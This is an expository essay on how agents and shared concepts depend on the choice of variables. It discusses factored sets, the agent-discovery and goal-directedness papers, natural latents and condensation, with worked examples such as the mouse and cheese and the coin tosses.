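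But suppose Ann and Ben learned how to make decisions from the same book. If Ann treats her choice and Ben's as separate factors, she is wrong according to the detailed factorisation, because the two choices' histories overlap. A defender of a single factorisation can say that Ann is making a simplifying assumption. Garrabrant similarly suggests that an agent that is part of the world has to work with approximations, and may assume orthogonality in order to decide, even where it holds only roughly.

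A pluralist could answer that Ann can't deliberate without treating her choice as free, so her factorisation is no less legitimate than the physicist's. Her need to deliberate is a good reason to use it, but a useful approximation can still be false. The physicist can also explain that Ann's approximation will mislead her whenever the book's effect is large enough to matter, while Ann can't similarly explain where the physicist goes wrong.

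The case for a single factorisation still relies on finding a suitable coarse variable each time. Garrabrant gives examples of possible variables, but no general method for finding one. He says only that factored sets may help resolve these loops. He also accepts that there are many systems of time, and hopes that they are connected predictably.

### Whether agents depend on the choice of variables

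So far we have assumed that we know which variable is an agent's choice. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, try to find this out by experiment. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If we usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left.

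Kenton and colleagues represent this by giving each variable a *mechanism*, a further variable that fixes how the first depends on its causes. Ordinary arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position and then to whether it gets the cheese. Arrows also run from the mechanisms for position and cheese to the mechanism for choice, because the mouse adapts its rule for choosing to the ice and the cheese. The arrows between mechanisms run against the usual order, and Kenton and colleagues note that this closely matches Garrabrant's idea that the future affects the past.

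A further test removes the effect of the mouse's position on whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. Under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change, the procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and goals in a system.

Kenton and colleagues allow some loops, whereas Garrabrant tries to remove them all. Two players can each adapt to the other's rule, so arrows may run both ways between the mechanisms. Such a loop can have no solution, one or several, just as a game can have different numbers of equilibria.

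The results depend on which variables we include. If we leave out whether the mouse gets the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the goal. If we leave out the mouse's choice, the procedure labels its position as the decision. Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame, their term for the choice of variables.

Whether a system is an agent also depends on where we draw its boundary. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater started to cool the room, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

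The number of agents can also depend on the level of detail. In one kind of machine learning system, a component called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. A detailed graph has two agents, because the actor adapts to the critic's estimates while the critic adapts to the actual rewards. A coarser graph of the same system has one agent, which adapts to the rewards. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate.

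These examples support pluralism less than they might seem to. The description of the mouse leaves out the cheese variable, so it is incomplete, and the coarse graph of the learning system uses only some of the variables in the detailed one. Neither is an alternative description that keeps all the information but divides it into different variables.

Kenton and colleagues don't have a procedure for choosing the variables, but they offer some advice, including that a value of one variable should never rule out a value of another. This excludes any list that contains both the Go player's forecast and the detailed result, since a fight on the left rules out every final position with the fight on the right. So their method can't use Garrabrant's way of removing the loop unless the forecast and the result are in separate models.

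In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that this approach requires someone to label each variable by hand as a mechanism or an ordinary variable, and that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. They instead measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. The score is the average improvement in the log probability assigned to what the system does.

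In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can tell where it is. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. (A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts systematic failure as well as success.)

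This measure gives degrees of goal-directedness, but it still depends on which variables we record. If we record which way the mouse goes but not where the cheese is, we see it go left and right equally often. Random behaviour scores zero, so the mouse no longer appears to have a goal.

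## Two observers with different variables

Two observers can also record the same data, predict it equally well, and still explain it with different hidden variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised this worry about scientific theories. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks which hidden variables such observers must still share.

Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a simple case. A writer tosses a fair coin to choose a topic, animals or tools, and then picks each word of a text independently from that topic's list. The animal list is "cat" and "dog", and the tool list is "hammer" and "saw". Suppose the text has two words. Alice explains it with the topic. Bob, who has no concept of a topic, uses the first word as his basic variable and has a rule for which second words can follow it. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every text. Their variables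 differ, but Bob's determines Alice's. If the first word is "cat", for example, the topic must be animals.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell call hidden variables *latents*. They assume that both observers divide the data into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination. Each observer's latent must also explain the whole connection between the parts. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

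- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent.
- *Redundancy*: each part alone determines the latent.

The topic meets both conditions. Bob's latent meets the first, because once we know the first word, that word can't vary with the second word. But it fails the second condition, because we can't tell from "dog" in second place whether the first word was "cat" or "dog".

If Alice's latent A is natural and Bob's latent B satisfies mediation, then B determines A. The proof takes three steps:

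1. By redundancy, we can calculate A from X₁ alone, as f(X₁), or from X₂ alone, as g(X₂), and the two answers always agree.
2. Given B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too.
3. But f(X₁) and g(X₂) are equal, and a variable that is independent of itself is constant. So given B, A has only one possible value.

Alice can't get this guarantee with any other kind of latent. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, as he did with the first word, or X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of whichever he chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

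Two natural latents for the same parts therefore determine each other, so a variable non-realist would call them one variable. Any factors that fix either X₁ or X₂ also fix A, so A is before both parts in Garrabrant's order in every factored set model of the data.

### A thousand coin tosses

Real data rarely meets the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The entropy H(A | X₁) is the average number of bits we still need to record A once we know X₁. The mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | B) is the number of bits that each part still carries about the other once we know B. The approximate theorem is

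H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂).

The first term on the right is Bob's mediation error, and the other two are Alice's redundancy errors. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Somebody tosses it 2,000 times, in two batches of 1,000. Let A be whether most of the first batch came up heads. The first batch settles A, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The bias therefore determines A to within about 0.12 bits (2 × 0.058). If we keep the two redundancy errors separate, the bound falls to 0.058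 bits, because one of them is zero.

This A satisfies redundancy but not mediation, since the batches stay correlated after we learn which side came up more often in the first batch. The bias itself is a better candidate for a natural latent. Suppose we split 1,000 tosses into halves. The halves are independent given the bias, and the share of heads in 500 tosses has a standard error of at most √(0.25/500), about 0.022, so each half determines the bias to within a few percentage points. For a coin with a bias of 0.6, one half might have 61% heads and the other 58%.

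No finite number of tosses can fix every digit of the bias, so we have to round it to meet the redundancy condition. Suppose we record only which tenth of the scale from 0 to 1 it falls in, which takes 3.3 bits. Either half of the tosses then leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the tenth, mostly for biases near a boundary. But rounding also weakens mediation, because the halves share about 3.4 bits of information and about 0.6 of these remain after we learn the tenth. Narrower bands would reduce the mediation error but increase the redundancy error. So the bias nearly qualifies, with an error of around half a bit on each condition.

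The result of the first toss falls far short, because the second half of the tosses leaves about 0.7 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about it, and learning the result removes only about 0.3 of the 3.4 bits that the halves share.

The grouping also matters. If we treat each toss as a separate part, even the bias fails badly, because a single toss tells us little about it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend combining observations into a few large parts. Their other main example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and distant chunks are approximately independent given the temperature.

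### Condensation

A natural latent captures what all the parts share, but data often has several layers of shared structure. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* covers all the layers together. It starts from a list of given variables. In his review *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski prefers to think of these variables as questions we want to answer.

Demski describes an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook is labelled with one or more questions, and the notebooks labelled with a given question must together contain its answer. Visitors can ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The clerk's workload is the total amount of text fetched. Each notebook corresponds to a latent variable.

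The cost cannot be lower than the entropy of the answers. If it equals that entropy for every set of questions, the condensation is *perfect*. Here are the costs in bits for a text of three words, where each question asks for one word.

| Notebooks | One word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| one for each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
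| one for the topic, one for each word's remaining bit | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| the same, but word 1 kept whole and the topic listed only under words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Ordinary compression minimises only the total storage needed, so the first row is good enough. Condensation requires the third row, where small questions can be answered by reading little of the stored data. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) calls this property "local relevance".

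The topic gets its own notebook only because visitors may ask about several words at once. If they always asked about one, a separate notebook for each word would require no more fetching, as the first column shows. Demski thinks the assumption that visitors may ask about several words is hard to justify except by the results it leads to. He also points out that the theory ignores the work the clerk does after fetching the notebooks.

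The usual way to calculate the cost is the *conditioned score*, which counts only what each notebook adds to the notebooks with broader labels, since the clerk always fetches those too.

In any two perfect condensations of the same questions, the notebooks whose labels include all of a given set of questions must together hold equivalent information. Their combined contents in either condensation determine their combined contents in the other. In the example, only the topic notebook's label includes all three words, so every perfect condensation must have a notebook equivalent to it.

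The notebooks for single words can differ between solutions. One solution might record whether the first word is in {cat, hammer} or {dog, saw}, and another whether it is in {cat, saw} or {dog, hammer}. Either answer identifies the word once we know the topic. The second is the XOR of the first and the topic, so the two are related like colour and grue.

### When the solutions are only approximate

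Eisenstat discusses approximate cases in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). He calls a condensation *almost perfect* if it meets three conditions, each up to a small error. First, only a few latents contribute to each given variable. Second, we can recover each latent from the latents above it and any large enough group of the variables it contributes to. Third, the latents satisfy independence relations like those of a causal graph.

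How closely two such solutions must correspond depends on whether they are *well separated*, which roughly means that no two of their latents contribute to nearly the same variables.

| Well-separated solutions | Guaranteed correspondence |
|---|---|
| both | each latent matches one latent in the other solution |
| one | each latent in that solution matches a group of latents in the other |
| neither | a few latents in one solution determine each latent in the other |

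Eisenstat describes these results informally and leaves the full statements and proofs for later.

Eisenstat illustrates the weakest case with a random walk, in which a walker moves one step up or down at each moment. We can explain the walker's positions with latents that record the position near the middle of the walk, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Suppose Alice's first latent is the position at step 512 and Bob's is the position at step 500. The position at step 512 typically varies by about 23 steps from one walk to another, but by only about 3.5 once we know the position at step 500. Adding one or two of Bob's later latents improves the estimate further. But none of Bob's latents needs to be the same variable as Alice's. Eisenstat doesn't know whether a closer correspondence is possible.

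### When there is nothing to share

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent may not exist. Suppose it rains in each of two towns on half of all days, and the towns have the same weather on 90% of days. Alice uses the first town's weather to explain this correlation, and Bob uses the second's. A third observer posits a regional weather system that each town follows about 95% of the time. All three make the same predictions, and all three latents satisfy mediation. But only a constant can be calculated with certainty both from the first town's weather alone and from the second's alone, so Alice's and Bob's latents have no variable in common. Approximate latents don't help much either, because the obvious candidates all have errors of about half a bit, and the weather in each town carries only one bit.

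Perfect condensation can also be impossible. Demski traces this to a quantity called interaction information, which can be negative. Suppose the symbol factory makes both number and colour fair, and visitors ask about number, colour and grue. Each answer contains one bit, any two together contain two bits, and all three together also contain two. A visitor who asks any two questions must therefore receive everything, so no notebook can list only one question. Let p be the total size of the notebooks that list two questions and t the size of the one that lists all three. Then p + t = 2. Asking the three questions separately takes 3 bits in total, which counts each two-question notebook twice and the three-question notebook three times, so 2p + 3t = 3. The only solution is p = 3 and t = −1, which is impossible because a notebook cannot have a negative size.

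### Whether the approximations hold up

The translation theorem allows errors in the latents, but it assumes that the observers make identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell dropped that assumption in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). For example, suppose Alice is certain that two strings of 1,000 random bits are copies of each other. Bob gives this a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, and otherwise expects the strings to be independent. If the strings are copies, an ideal code based on Alice's beliefs takes 1,000 bits to record them, and one based on Bob's takes 1,050, so by this measure their predictions differ by only 5%. But the whole string is a natural latent for Alice, while a constant is very nearly a natural latent for Bob.

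One could reply that short but decisive evidence ought to change people's concepts, so Bob would agree with Alice soon after seeing the first 60 bits match. But the guarantee would then apply only once the observers have learned enough to agree closely.

The redundancy condition has caused difficulties too. Wentworth and Lorell previously used a looser version, in which one part can leave the latent uncertain as long as the other part adds little more about it. The coin's unrounded bias does fairly well by this standard, since one half of the tosses gives about 3.9 bits about it and the other half adds about 0.5. In the post introducing their 2025 paper, they reported a proof that a strict latent exists whenever a looser one does.

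In October 2025, however, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that another of their proofs, about whether approximate redundancy survives when we resample a latent, was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) replaced it with a proof that uses a different measure of error. Researchers who later worked on the step from looser to strict latents treated that step as a conjecture, proved only for the case without errors. The inequality for H(A | B) doesn't depend on any of this, because it uses the strict condition throughout.

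### Who divides the data?

Both theories also need the observers to agree on how to divide the data, because a different division can change the natural latent. In the two-word text, let X₁ still be the first word, but let X₂ record whether each word is in {cat, hammer} or {dog, saw}. Together, X₁ and X₂ still determine both words. The natural latent is now whether the first word is in {cat, hammer}. Each part determines it, and once we know it, X₁ adds only the topic and X₂ adds only which set the second word is in, which are independent. The topic is no longer a natural latent, because X₂ carries no information about it.

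This division looks contrived only to someone who already regards words as the units. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, which would rule this division out, but their mathematics doesn't require that separation. If we do insist on it, the choice of latent depends on a division we brought to the data. Demski reports that Eisenstat avoids the term "observable variables" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame.

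Kirchner encountered this problem when he calculated condensation scores for features of small language models, treating each position in a short passage as a separate given variable. On the openings of children's stories, where phrases like "once upon a time" recur in the same positions, a sparse autoencoder found shared features that improved the score. On random passages from the web, no method improved on storing each word separately by more than about 0.1 bits. He attributes this to using positions as the given variables, and suggests that grammatical units such as phrases might work better. He didn't test whether two good solutions contain the same concepts, which is the subject of Eisenstat's theorem.

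### Agreement on some variables

The parts that share a natural latent can't be factors in Garrabrant's sense. If X₁ and X₂ formed a factorisation and every world had positive probability, every combination of their values would be possible. f(X₁) and g(X₂) could then be equal in every world only if both were constant. The topic is a natural latent because "cat" never appears with "hammer", a combination that factors would allow.

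The latent, here the topic, can itself be a factor. The three-word texts form sixteen possible worlds, which we can factorise into the topic and one yes-or-no question about each word. We can ask either whether the word is in {cat, hammer} or whether it is in {cat, saw}, which gives 2³ = 8 factorisations. All eight contain the topic, fit the probabilities and give a perfect condensation. So two observers can be forced to agree on the topic and still have different factorisations.

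Unequal probabilities can narrow the choice, as they did between colour and grue. If the writer picks "cat" for 70% of animal words and "hammer" for 70% of tool words, only the factorisation that uses {cat, hammer} for every word still fits. But Eisenstat's conditioned score doesn't distinguish the eight factorisations, because once the clerk has the topic notebook, either question about a word adds the same 0.88 bits.

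Demski says that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective, because it suggests a universally correct way of representing things, and that Eisenstat wants only to explain what different agents have in common. But Demski adds that Eisenstat's own theorem gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to translation. The theorem supports that claim for a fixed list of questions. Finding a unique factorisation this way would also require a reason to prefer one list, since dividing the two-word text differently can replace the topic with "cat or hammer".
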